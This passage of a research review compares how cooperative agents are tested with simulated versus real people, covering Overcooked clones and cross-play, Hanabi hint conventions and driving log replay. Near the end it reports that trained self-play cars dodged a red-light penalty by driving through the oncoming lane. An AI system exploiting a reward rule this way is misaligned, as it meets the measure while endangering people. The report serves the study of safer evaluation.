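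Li and colleagues' result in Coordination Ring is the clearest case of two agents ranking differently with a clone than with people. In the recordings, MEP always went counterclockwise, and people noticed this and adjusted their movements to it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and could lead to more conflicts. The clone couldn't learn MEP's habit during the game, so MEP scored lower with the clone.

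Li and colleagues suggest that MEP's predictability made people misjudge how much it contributed. That seems too harsh, because a partner whose next move is obvious is useful, and MEP also scored slightly more points with people in this kitchen. Across all kitchens, though, people who had played with both agents preferred COLE. Their preference averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference.

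A fixed habit doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also had fixed preferences in Coordination Ring, but people kept colliding with them. One reason may be that those agents' preferred direction depended on the part of the task, while MEP always went the same way, which is easier to learn in a one-minute game.

MEP's result is good news for safety, but its score with people depended partly on those people adjusting to it. People can avoid a machine that always does the same thing only if they have had time to learn its pattern and are paying attention. Someone who was new to the kitchen, or looking at a phone, might have collided with MEP as often as the clone did.

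Cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together, is even easier to run than a test with a clone because it needs no human recordings. Kang and colleagues' results show that it can be misleading. The table gives each agent's average cross-play score over the five kitchens and its average deliveries per game with people. E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random.

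| Agent | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking came first by both measures, but the order below it changed a lot. FCP beat both E3T and MEP in cross-play in all five kitchens, yet people delivered far more soups with E3T and MEP. A developer who could test only two agents with people, and chose them by cross-play, would have left out the agent that was second-best with people. The self-play average is misleading because it comes mostly from Asymmetric Advantages, where strangers hardly need to coordinate. In the other four kitchens, self-play averaged only 68.

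### Weaknesses of the cloned proxy as a test

Zhang and colleagues trained their held-out test clones on only five recorded games per kitchen, or three in Forced Coordination, so each clone reflects the habits of a few players.

The clones used by Li, Kang, Zhang, Ahmad and their colleagues all come from the same recordings, the games that Carroll and colleagues collected for their 2019 paper. When researchers across a field keep testing methods on the same few players, they will tend to publish the ones that happen to suit those players. Keeping a clone out of one agent's training doesn't prevent this, because earlier papers have already shown which methods do well with it.

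A held-out clone is also not fully independent of the clone an agent trained with. Carroll and colleagues made both of their clones from one set of recordings, and they acknowledge that the training clone was probably closer to the test clone than to a real person. A test with the second clone shows whether an agent has learned the quirks of the first, but not whether it has learned mistakes that both clones share, such as getting stuck against a wall or never changing strategy.

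Clones are still useful. Tests with them correctly predicted that self-play agents would do worse than clone-trained ones, and that FCP needed to include less-skilled partners in training. Such tests seem good at detecting large coordination failures, but much less reliable for small differences, actual scores and anything that depends on people adapting.

### How implementation details change the results

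Studies disagree partly because agents with the same name can be trained differently. The original FCP agent trained with partners from 32 self-play runs, and a third of those partners were untrained. Kang and colleagues used ten runs and saved each partner after 10, 20 and 30 million training steps. Their FCP agent therefore never practiced with an untrained partner, and even its earliest partners may have been fairly competent.

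Strouse and colleagues had already shown that such choices have large effects. With the held-out clone, FCP made 8.4 deliveries per game after training with partners from four self-play runs and 10.6 after training with partners from 32. Removing the less skilled partners reduced deliveries far more than using fewer runs did. This could explain why FCP did so poorly with people in Kang and colleagues' study, though nobody has tested that explanation.

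Population training shows a similar effect. It did no better than self-play in the 2019 study, which used three agents, but Strouse and colleagues used 32 and found a clear improvement. They suspect that the three agents had become too similar.

Extra components can matter as much as the main idea, so some of an agent's advantage may come from a component that the other agents could also have used. Kang and colleagues' agent includes a component, borrowed from E3T, that predicts the partner's next action. Without it, the agent's cross-play score in Coordination Ring dropped from 316 to 193. That drop is larger than the difference between many of the methods in their comparison, and it has nothing to do with blocking states.

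The starting position can change a comparison between agents. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Li and colleagues found that when paired with the clone, the agents compared with COLE scored only about a third as much from the left-hand room as from the right, while COLE scored well from both. A test that always put the agent on the right would have missed most of the difference between COLE and the others.

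Other details affect only people. Carroll and colleagues ran 400 steps in a minute, and Strouse and colleagues ran 300. A simulated partner chooses one action per step at any speed, but a person has a third more time to react in the slower game. This might make the same agent look easier to work with, and no test with a simulated partner would reveal the difference. Pay can also affect how people play. Strouse and colleagues paid people ten cents for each soup, and Li and colleagues paid a bonus for reaching a target score, so people in both studies had a reason to step aside for an agent that does not yield.

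These differences make comparisons of scores across studies unreliable. They also make it hard to tell whether a method failed with people because its simulated partners were unrealistic or because the study tested a weaker version of the method.

### Collisions, interference and frustration

Kang and colleagues came closest to measuring whether agents yield. They counted collisions, meaning moves that failed because the other cook was in the way, and divided them by the number of deliveries. When paired with people, the state-blocking agent averaged the fewest collisions per delivery across the five kitchens. People also rated it highest for coordination.

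This is evidence of smoother movement, but dividing collisions by deliveries makes it harder to interpret. The state-blocking agent made 2.9 deliveries per game and the self-play agent made 1.2. If both had collided with people equally often, the state-blocking agent would still have had less than half as many collisions per delivery. Collisions per minute would be a better safety measure, perhaps reported with deliveries to identify agents that avoid collisions by staying in a corner.

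The collision count also doesn't show who gave way. It includes both a person walking into a waiting agent and an agent pushing forward until the person moves. Carroll and colleagues described stand-offs that ended only when the person gave way, and the count would not distinguish these from stand-offs in which the agent backed down.

Strouse and colleagues used a more indirect measure, the share of steps in which a player moved. FCP moved in 35% of steps, more than the other agents, and the researchers took this as a sign that it got stuck less often. People rarely moved, and self-play agents hardly ever encounter a partner who stands still while thinking, so a person who pauses in a corridor is new to them. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

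After each game, Zhang and colleagues had participants rate on a five-point scale whether the agent frequently got in their way and whether its behavior was frustrating. CECP received lower ratings than the other agents on both, and higher ratings for adapting to the person. Both kitchens in the study were loops where cooks easily block each other, so they were well suited to these questions. However, each person played only one short game with each agent, so the ratings don't show how someone would feel about a partner's habits after a week.

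Zhang and colleagues also found that in Cramped Room, CECP was more likely to move away from a simulated partner that was still in the early stages of training. This looks like caution, and keeping clear of a clumsy partner would be desirable with people too. But their human participants didn't play in Cramped Room, so there is no evidence on whether the behavior transfers.

There are some signs that safe behavior learned with simulated partners might not fully transfer to people. CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimate of a person's skill loosely matched how much experience that person reported. But its predictions were less accurate for people who scored lower. Accurate predictions would have been most useful with unskilled players, because they are the most likely to do something unexpected.

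Kang and colleagues counted collisions only in the games with people, and Zhang and colleagues' ratings could only come from people, so neither study can show whether an agent that rarely obstructs a clone also rarely obstructs a person. The missing collision data would be easy to get, since collisions can also be counted in recordings of games with the clone.

None of these measures records harm. A collision in Overcooked wastes one step, and frustration is unpleasant but not dangerous. At most, the measures show whether an agent generally tends to make room for others. A robot carrying hot oil through a real kitchen would need a much stronger safety guarantee.

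### Unit tests for rare situations

In Overcooked, as in driving, rare failures can be hard to see in an average score. A situation that ruins one game in 100 lowers the average by only 1%, and differences between training runs can easily be larger than that.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, proposed testing collaborative agents the way programmers test software with unit tests, which each check one piece of code in one situation. Developers would look for unusual situations and unusual partner behavior, place the agent in them directly, and check that it responds sensibly. Knott and colleagues built a set of these tests for Overcooked and used it to evaluate three proposals for making agents more robust. The tests revealed effects of those proposals that the average score generally didn't show. According to Strouse and colleagues,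 one finding was that training with several clones instead of one made agents more robust with unfamiliar partners.

Many of the problems described above would make good unit tests. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents kept trying to carry soup through a corner of Cramped Room where a person was standing. A test could place a motionless partner in that corner, start the agent with soup in hand, and require it to take the other route within a few steps. Another could send a partner the wrong way around Coordination Ring and check whether the agent ever backs up.

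Li and colleagues recorded a failure that shows why such tests are useful. One version of COLE, trained without self-play, was heading for a plate when it met an agent from another method carrying a plate to the pot. The two blocked each other for about 11 seconds and took another seven to recover, losing almost a third of a one-minute game. Yet with the held-out clone, this version scored higher than the standard version in two of the five kitchens, so a developer who looked only at those averages might have chosen it.

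Unit tests also suit safety because the developer decides what counts as passing. A test can require the agent to give way even when pushing through would deliver more soup. But somebody has to think of each situation first. The 41 games that Carroll and colleagues left out of their results would be a good source of ideas, since some of the players seem to have been trying to break the agent.

Passing such a test with a scripted partner doesn't mean an agent will yield to a person. The scripted partner stands in the corner for as long as the test requires, while a person may step aside, step back and then reach for the same plate. Knott and colleagues' method makes rare situations easy to test, but the partner is still simulated.

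## Hanabi: hints, hidden conventions and lost lives

A collision in Overcooked wastes a moment, but a misunderstanding in Hanabi can lose the team one of its three shared lives. Misunderstandings are also easy to study in Hanabi, because players can communicate only through their moves. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a hint that literally tells a player only that a certain card is green. If the two players have agreed to name a card's color only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this now". A player who reads that meaning into a hint from a partner who didn't intend it will probably play a card that doesn't fit.

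Lives are a reasonable model of a safety margin, since losing one leaves the team with less room for later mistakes. Some hand-written Hanabi programs treat them this way. One called Piers plays cards that are at least 60% likely to fit while the team has more than one life, and only cards that are certain to fit when it has one left. But a lost life harms nobody, and risking one can be the right move, such as when the deck is about to run out. The rate of lost lives therefore measures how teams use their safety margin and doesn't indicate how often people would get hurt.

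### People with a learned and a rule-based partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, paired people with two AI partners. One was trained by other-play, which shuffles the card colors during training to prevent arbitrary codes. The other was SmartBot, a hand-written program that, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), uses common human conventions. Siu and colleagues expected the learned agent to score higher and people to prefer it, because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners.

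Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied. After every game they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), although a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. People favored SmartBot on seven of the eight direct comparisons, including trust, reliability and how well each side understood the other. They were split on the eighth, mental workload. One person earned 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

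The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. After the learned agent ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people found the learned agent undemanding only because they had given up on working with it.

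The study's only objective measure was the score, so it doesn't show which partner led teams to lose more lives. The preferences still matter for safety, because a person who has stopped trying to understand an agent's signals is also likely to miss a warning.

### Human proxies from 147,000 games

Each session in that study took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, which is slow for a developer who wants to test a new agent every week. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built simulated people, or proxies, to test agents with instead. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow a published system of conventions. They used these games to train four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

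Each proxy began as a behavior clone with a memory of the game so far. It then trained in self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. Cornelisse and colleagues used a similar penalty to train the driving agents themselves, whereas these proxies serve as partners for testing other agents.

The self-play stage was necessary because the plain clones lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in too many games when they played with copies of themselves. This happened in 11% and 18% of games for the two-player clones, and in 76% and 66% for the three-player clones. After the self-play stage, no proxy scored zero in more than 0.34% of games.

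The recordings may partly explain the collapse. The lowest score was 1 in the two-player games and 2 in the three-player games, so the clones had no examples of a team losing its last life. Bard and colleagues observed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so such data also tends to leave out games that were going badly. An early mistake can therefore put a clone in a situation its data doesn't cover, and the third mistake ends the game.

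Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether self-play had made the proxies less human. The proxies scored well when paired with the original clones, which suggests that they had kept the same conventions. In recorded games they had not trained on, they predicted the player's move 63% of the time with two players and about 44% with three, slightly less often than the clones did. They also resembled people in how often they gave hints (45% to 48% of opportunities in two-player games, compared with 47% for people) and in how much information they had about the cards they played.

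All of these checks use the same group of players, and the last two are averages, so a proxy could pass them and still misread an unusual hint. None compares how often proxies and people lose lives. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be games between the proxies and real people, which they leave to future work.

The proxies do make it hard to tune an agent to the test, a problem in Overcooked research, where several groups have tested their agents with clones of the same few players. Researchers can't download the proxies, and must register an experiment in advance to get a single run of 1,000 games through a server.

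The first results differ from those in Overcooked. Fictitious Co-Play, which did best with people in Strouse and colleagues' study, averaged 14.0 points with the two-player proxies. An agent trained with a clone of the small public dataset averaged 19.4, and one trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human data, averaged 21.0. The other-play agent averaged 13.9 but had a median of 19, so its games tended to go either well or very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had a median of zero even when its instructions described the players' conventions, which means it lost all three lives in at least half of its 100 games.

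### The convention gap

A lost life doesn't reveal whether the players misunderstood each other or just took a gamble. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, approach this by calculating how risky each play would be for someone who took every hint literally. For play $i$, let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the card doesn't fit, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over $N$ plays,

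$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one. A positive gap means players lost fewer lives than the literal information predicts for the cards they chose.

In one worked example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Counting the cards that are already visible leaves these copies:

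| | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight possible cards would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap for these plays would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games when three conditions hold:

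- the shuffle is fair;
- the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal response they produce, such as which cards a hint points to;
- the player uses only the record of the game, with no outside information.

Under these conditions, every order of the deck that fits the record is equally likely, so $\hat p_i$ is the true chance of failure. The second condition is so strict that a partner breaks it just by preferring to point out playable cards. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its color meets it. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays.

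If the shuffle was fair and nobody had outside information, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content, but it doesn't prove that the players shared a convention. In one simulation, the gap reached 15.5 percentage points even though the partner just hinted playable cards and the receiver always played the hinted card.

### When people read too much into a hint

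Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games between people on hanab.live, 4,900 simulated games between rule-based programs, and 2,040 games from an older experiment in which people played with one of three programs, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives hints that add missing information. Intentional chooses each hint to get the person to take a particular action. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as instructions. Because all three programs are hand-written, the results show how people's habits fit with different partners but don't test how well training with simulated people works.

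| Whose plays | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI with AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

By the literal measure, people took about the same risk with all three programs, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. People seem to have read hints as suggestions to play a card, whether or not the program used hints that way. When a person played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two programs.

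Yet Outer's hints were slightly more informative in the literal sense, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the person's hand, against 36% for the others. A developer who judged hints by this measure would have chosen Outer, the partner with which people lost the most lives.

Plays of cards that no hint had pointed to are an even clearer warning. When people played such cards with other people, the literal information implied a 69% failure rate, but only 22% of the plays failed. With AI partners, it implied 72%, and 84% failed. On hanab.live, a player can often infer from the partner's other moves that an unhinted card is safe. The failure rate with the AI partners may have been higher than the literal information implied because these programs tended to hint playable cards, which made the remaining cards less likely to be playable.

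The comparison between programs is the strongest evidence here, because each game used a randomly chosen program. The difference between Outer and the other two also appeared among people who had played with more than one program. Two people accounted for 53% of all the human plays, but leaving them out hardly changed the result. The comparison between human-human games and human-AI games is less reliable, because the two sets of games came from different websites and different groups of players.

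In 82% of the AI pairs' plays, the card was certain to fit. The programs therefore had little to misunderstand, and their gap of −0.6 doesn't mean that they misunderstood each other. For the same reason, a developer who tested only AI pairs would learn little about how people would interpret the programs' hints.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better cooperation either. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 percentage points and failed 15% of the time. Outer and Intentional had gaps near zero on their own plays and almost never failed, because they almost never played an uncertain card. Fukushima and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the score.

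The scoring rule can also hide lost lives. If teams keep their points after losing all three lives, human-AI teams average 12.1 and AI-AI teams 11.7. If those teams score zero, as the published rules require, the averages are 7.2 and 10.7. The lenient rule makes the two kinds of team look similar, although 57% of human-AI games and 26% of AI-AI games ended when the team lost its last life.

The same comparison suggests that the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues lose all their lives less often than real players do. Human pairs averaged 20.3 points under the lenient rule and 18.5 under the strict one. A team that loses its last life forfeits at most 24 points under the strict rule, so at least 7% of these human teams must have lost all their lives. The two-player proxies did so in at most 0.1% of games with copies of themselves. Some of the people may have given up on purpose, but an agent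 that practices only with these proxies will rarely see a team lose all its lives.

### Off-belief learning, level by level

In ordinary self-play, an agent learns what a hint means from its partner's current habits, and the partner is learning from the agent at the same time. This is how private codes develop. Off-belief learning (OBL) prevents it by separating the past from the future. The agent chooses the action that would be best if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had produced all past actions and the policy it is now learning, $\pi_1$, will produce all future ones:

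$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(x)\big].$$

$h$ is what the player has seen so far, and $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each full state of the game, including the player's hidden cards, if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. $V^{\pi_1}(x)$ is the expected score when everyone follows $\pi_1$ from state $x$ onward. In training, the agent samples a possible hand from $B_{\pi_0}(h)$, simulates play until its next turn, and learns from the result.

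At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the agent learns to use only a hint's literal content. It still expects sensible play in the future, so it has a reason to give useful hints. An agent trained to do its best with a random partner would have no such reason, because that partner would ignore the hints. Hu and colleagues showed this difference in a version of the cat-or-dog game where the first player can quit for a small guaranteed reward. The level-1 agent gave up points to remove the wall and earned the safe 5 points, while the agent trained for a random partner quit.

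Level 2 uses the level-1 agent as $\pi_0$, so the level-2 agent interprets past moves as if they were made by a player who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. For example, if a partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. The agent at each higher level interprets past moves as if the agent one level below had made them.

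Hu and colleagues prove that this process has only one result for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same conventions, and the developer doesn't have to list the game's symmetries, as other-play requires. But the proof covers only games in which players take turns. In a one-step game where both players choose at once, OBL is identical to self-play, so the two drivers at the junction would still need someone to decide whose choice comes first.

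The table combines Hu and colleagues' scores with Fukushima and colleagues' measurements of the same family of agents. The clone in the third column learned to imitate human games from another website, so that column doesn't show scores with real people. The last three columns come from self-play, with one trained agent per level.

| Level | Cross-play score | Score with human clone | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
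|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Other-play agents averaged 21.8 in cross-play, slightly more than level 1, but only 8.6 with the clone. As in Overcooked, agents ranked differently in cross-play than they did with a model of human play.

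The gap rises with each level because the agents choose cards that look riskier by the literal measure and still rarely fail. Level 1 takes the least literal risk but fails more than twice as often as any higher level. Ignoring implied meanings is therefore not necessarily safer, at least among partners whose choices carry them.

### Where the conventions lie

To find which hints carry the extra meaning, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, divided the plays of people and OBL agents by situation. Three quarters of level 5's gap came from one rule, playing a card as soon as the partner names its color. By the literal measure, such plays would fail 41% of the time, but they failed less than 1% of the time. People had almost the same gap as level 5 in this situation. The gap was largest in the middle of the game for both.

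The main difference was in hints that point to one card and mean another. Players on hanab.live teach a convention for such hints, called the finesse. The partner responds by playing a card that the hint didn't point to, and the convention determines which one. When people played an unhinted card straight after a color hint to another card, the literal failure probability was 70%, but only 6% of these plays failed. OBL agents rarely make this kind of play. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL may be unable to learn it, because each level interprets a hint only as if the level below had given it. The players come from a community that teaches its conventions, so people who play casually at home may not use the finesse.

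Agents can also replace one convention with another. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a color hint, the agents often played it a turn later, and the score fell by 2 points out of 24. They then blocked eight narrower kinds of play. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.8 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.8 points. A test that removes one convention at a time can therefore underestimate how much an agent depends on its partner sharing its conventions.

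The danger of that dependence shows when agents of different levels play together. Level-5 agents failed in about 1% of plays made straight after a color hint from a level-5 partner, but in 13% when the hint came from a level-1 partner, whose hints were more literal. The level-5 agent's policy was the same in both cases. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 averaged by two level-1 agents. This is the pattern to expect when an agent learns conventions with a simulated partner and then plays with someone who doesn't share them, although no people took part in these games.

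Clones can hide the opposite problem, in which people use a convention that the agent has never encountered. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on about 1,700 human games and paired it with a level-5 agent, since two copies of the clone lost all their lives in every game. The clone handled the common color-hint rule as well as level 5 did. But after color hints to a different card, its gap was −6 percentage points, compared with +61 for people. The cloning method was not the cause, since a clone of level-5 play, trained on a similar number of games, kept most of level 5's conventions. The human clone lost the rare conventions, which had few examples in the data.

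An agent could do well in tests with such a clone without understanding finesses. Fukushima and Puphal did not test Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, which learned from far more games and may have kept more of the rare conventions. Researchers could check this without new human players by measuring the proxies' gap after hints to a different card.

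## Driving and robots: recorded and simulated people

Misreading a signal loses the team a life in Hanabi, but on the road it can cause a crash. Driving researchers therefore measure safety by counting collisions instead of inferring it from a score. They rarely test an unfinished agent with live drivers, and often use log replay instead, in which other road users repeat recorded human movements and do not react to the agent.

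Many of the recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of short scenes that sensor-equipped cars captured in ordinary traffic. Researchers put the agent in the place of the recording car, give it that car's final position as its destination, and replay the recorded movements of everyone else.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that driving policies trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a small amount of human data reduces that risk. They trained driving policies through self-play and penalized them for departing from a policy trained to imitate human drivers.

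They tested each driver in 10,000 held-out nine-second scenes, both among copies of itself and among replayed recordings of people. For comparison, they tested SMART, a traffic model that learned by imitating recorded driving. They counted a collision as at-fault if the driver was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each kind of failure.

| Driver | Human driving used | Collisions in self-play | All collisions in replay | At-fault collisions in replay | Left the road in replay |
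|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored | 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the driver to 30 minutes of human driving data cut its at-fault collisions with replayed recordings of people by two thirds, and more data reduced them little further. SMART, which learned from the entire training set, had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the driver anchored to 30 minutes of data.

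How well safety carried over from self-play to replay depends on which collisions one counts. For at-fault collisions only, the gap in collision rate between the two tests was about 1.5 percentage points for plain self-play and close to 0.2 for anchored drivers. For all collisions, it was 1.7 points for plain self-play and 1.8 for the driver anchored to 30 minutes of data.

Collisions in which the agent was not at fault account for the difference. They happened in 0.6% of scenes with plain self-play and 1.3% with the driver anchored to 30 minutes of data. One likely reason is that anchored drivers are slower. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for plain self-play, and a replayed car won't brake for a slower agent ahead of it. A real driver usually would, so it is reasonable to leave these collisions out. But the same rule also leaves out collisions in which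 the agent cuts in front of someone and gets hit from behind. Distelzweig and colleagues count these collisions against the agent if it was changing lanes.

The anchored drivers also left the road more often. As a result, plain self-play and the driver anchored to 30 minutes of data both reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road in about 97% of scenes, so that overall score shows no benefit from the human data.

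Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated the severity of each at-fault crash from the sudden change in the agent's velocity. The largest change was 14.8 meters per second with plain self-play and 7.4 with an anchored driver. They report that 23.3% of plain self-play crashes exceeded 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 2.0% for the anchored driver. However, the severity figures for plain self-play imply an average change of at least 2.6 meters per second, while the reported average is 2.1. The anchored driver's crashes were probably milder, but it is hard to say by how much.

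The advantage was less clear in harder traffic. In the 200 scenes where other road users crossed the recording car's path most often, plain self-play had at-fault collisions with replayed people in 4.9% of runs. The rate was 2.6% for the driver anchored to 30 minutes of data and 2.8% for the one anchored to three hours, about the same as SMART's 2.7%.

Cornelisse and colleagues ran the same scenes with rule-based cars that keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Among drivers trained on 50,000 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8% for plain self-play and 2.8% and 3.6% for the two anchored drivers. The anchor made no clear difference for drivers trained on 10,000 scenes (3.2% without it, 3.5% and 3.0% with it), but it clearly helped those trained on 100 or fewer. With only 200 test scenes, small differences may be chance, but for well-trained drivers the anchor seems to help less with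 cars that react than with recordings.

The variety of road scenes in training also mattered a great deal. These scenes supply road layouts and starting positions, which are much easier to collect than human driving data. Drivers trained on only ten scenes had at-fault collisions in about 14% of replayed scenes, with or without an anchor.

### What log replay can and cannot show

A replayed driver never adjusts to make room for the agent, so log replay quickly exposes an agent that counts on others to get out of its way. But it also favors agents that keep to the original timing. Suppose a recorded driver at the junction waited for the recording car to pass. In the replay, that driver stops and starts at the same times. An agent that arrives on schedule can pass, but one that arrives two seconds late meets a car that has already pulled out and won't stop.

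Anchoring brings an agent closer to the recorded car's schedule. Measured along the route, the plain self-play driver was on average 13.3 meters from where the recorded car had been at the same moment, and the anchored driver was 5.6 meters away. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore come from arriving when the recorded drivers expected a car, rather than from handling other people better. Human timing is part of driving compatibly with people, so this benefit isn't just an artifact of the test. But log replay can't show how much of it would remain with drivers who react.

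The results of Distelzweig and colleagues show how much the choice of partner matters. On their 1,000 difficult scenes, a self-play driver had at-fault collisions in the following percentage of cases:

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Copies of the driver | 0.5% |
| Rule-based cars | 4.0% |
| Cars that imitate human driving | 4.6% |
| Replayed people | 21.2% |

The last figure is probably too high for real traffic, because many of the recorded drivers would have braked. Even a cautious rule-based planner had nearly twice as many at-fault collisions with replayed people as with rule-based cars (3.1% against 1.7%). The increase was far larger for the self-play driver, which suggests it relied more on others to react.

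Absolute collision rates also vary between studies. The self-play driver of Distelzweig and colleagues had at-fault collisions with replayed people in 9.5% of 1,000 random scenes from the Waymo dataset, while Cornelisse and colleagues measured 2.1% for theirs. Both groups trained in the same simulator, but they used different rewards and vehicle physics, and Distelzweig and colleagues count every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the agent's fault. Log replay is therefore more useful for comparing agents under identical conditions than for predicting a crash rate.

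A driving agent can overfit to replayed human drivers, just as an Overcooked agent can overfit to a clone. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly among them. These agents had fewer at-fault collisions in replay (0.2% to 0.3%) than among copies of themselves (0.8% to 1.2%), probably because they had never practiced with drivers who reacted to them.

Mixing recordings with cars that react might avoid this weakness. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a driver trained in a mix of recorded and rule-based traffic with drivers that also trained alongside copies of themselves (self-play). Across six simulated tests, adding self-play did not consistently improve performance.

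*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared log replay with cross-play. A policy trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its destination in only 42% of Singapore scenes. Further training through self-play on a map of Singapore raised this to over 90%, without any recordings of people driving there. The success rate measures performance, not safety, since a car can arrive late without endangering anyone.

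Success fell when the trained driver was tested with recorded human drivers instead of copies of itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to merges and yields that assume the other driver will reciprocate. Yet success hardly changed when they paired drivers from five separate training runs (cross-play). They attribute this consistency to the fact that every run started from a clone of human driving and stayed close to it. Cross-play can't reveal a mistaken expectation that all the runs share, so a developer who used only cross-play would have missed the drop.

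The side of the road people drive on, the textbook example of a convention, explained little of the clone's original failure. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, as in Boston, the clone's success rate rose only to 44%. They think differences in lane width, junction layout and traffic density mattered more.

### Missing rewards and failed conventions in Tartu

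*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* examines individual failures more closely. The Tartu researchers trained two self-play drivers on a map with 436 kilometers of lanes and then tested them in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62%, there was nobody the car needed to yield to.
- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
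- In 14%, or about 16 cases, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations result from how the reward was designed, not from failures to coordinate. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers gave no penalty for driving past either. Training won't teach a car to stop at an empty junction unless the reward encourages it, and more realistic partners would not change that.

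Some red-light violations have a similar cause. The penalty applied only when a car crossed a line drawn over its own lane while the light was red. In about 16% of 110 violations the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. Most of the others came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's rule.

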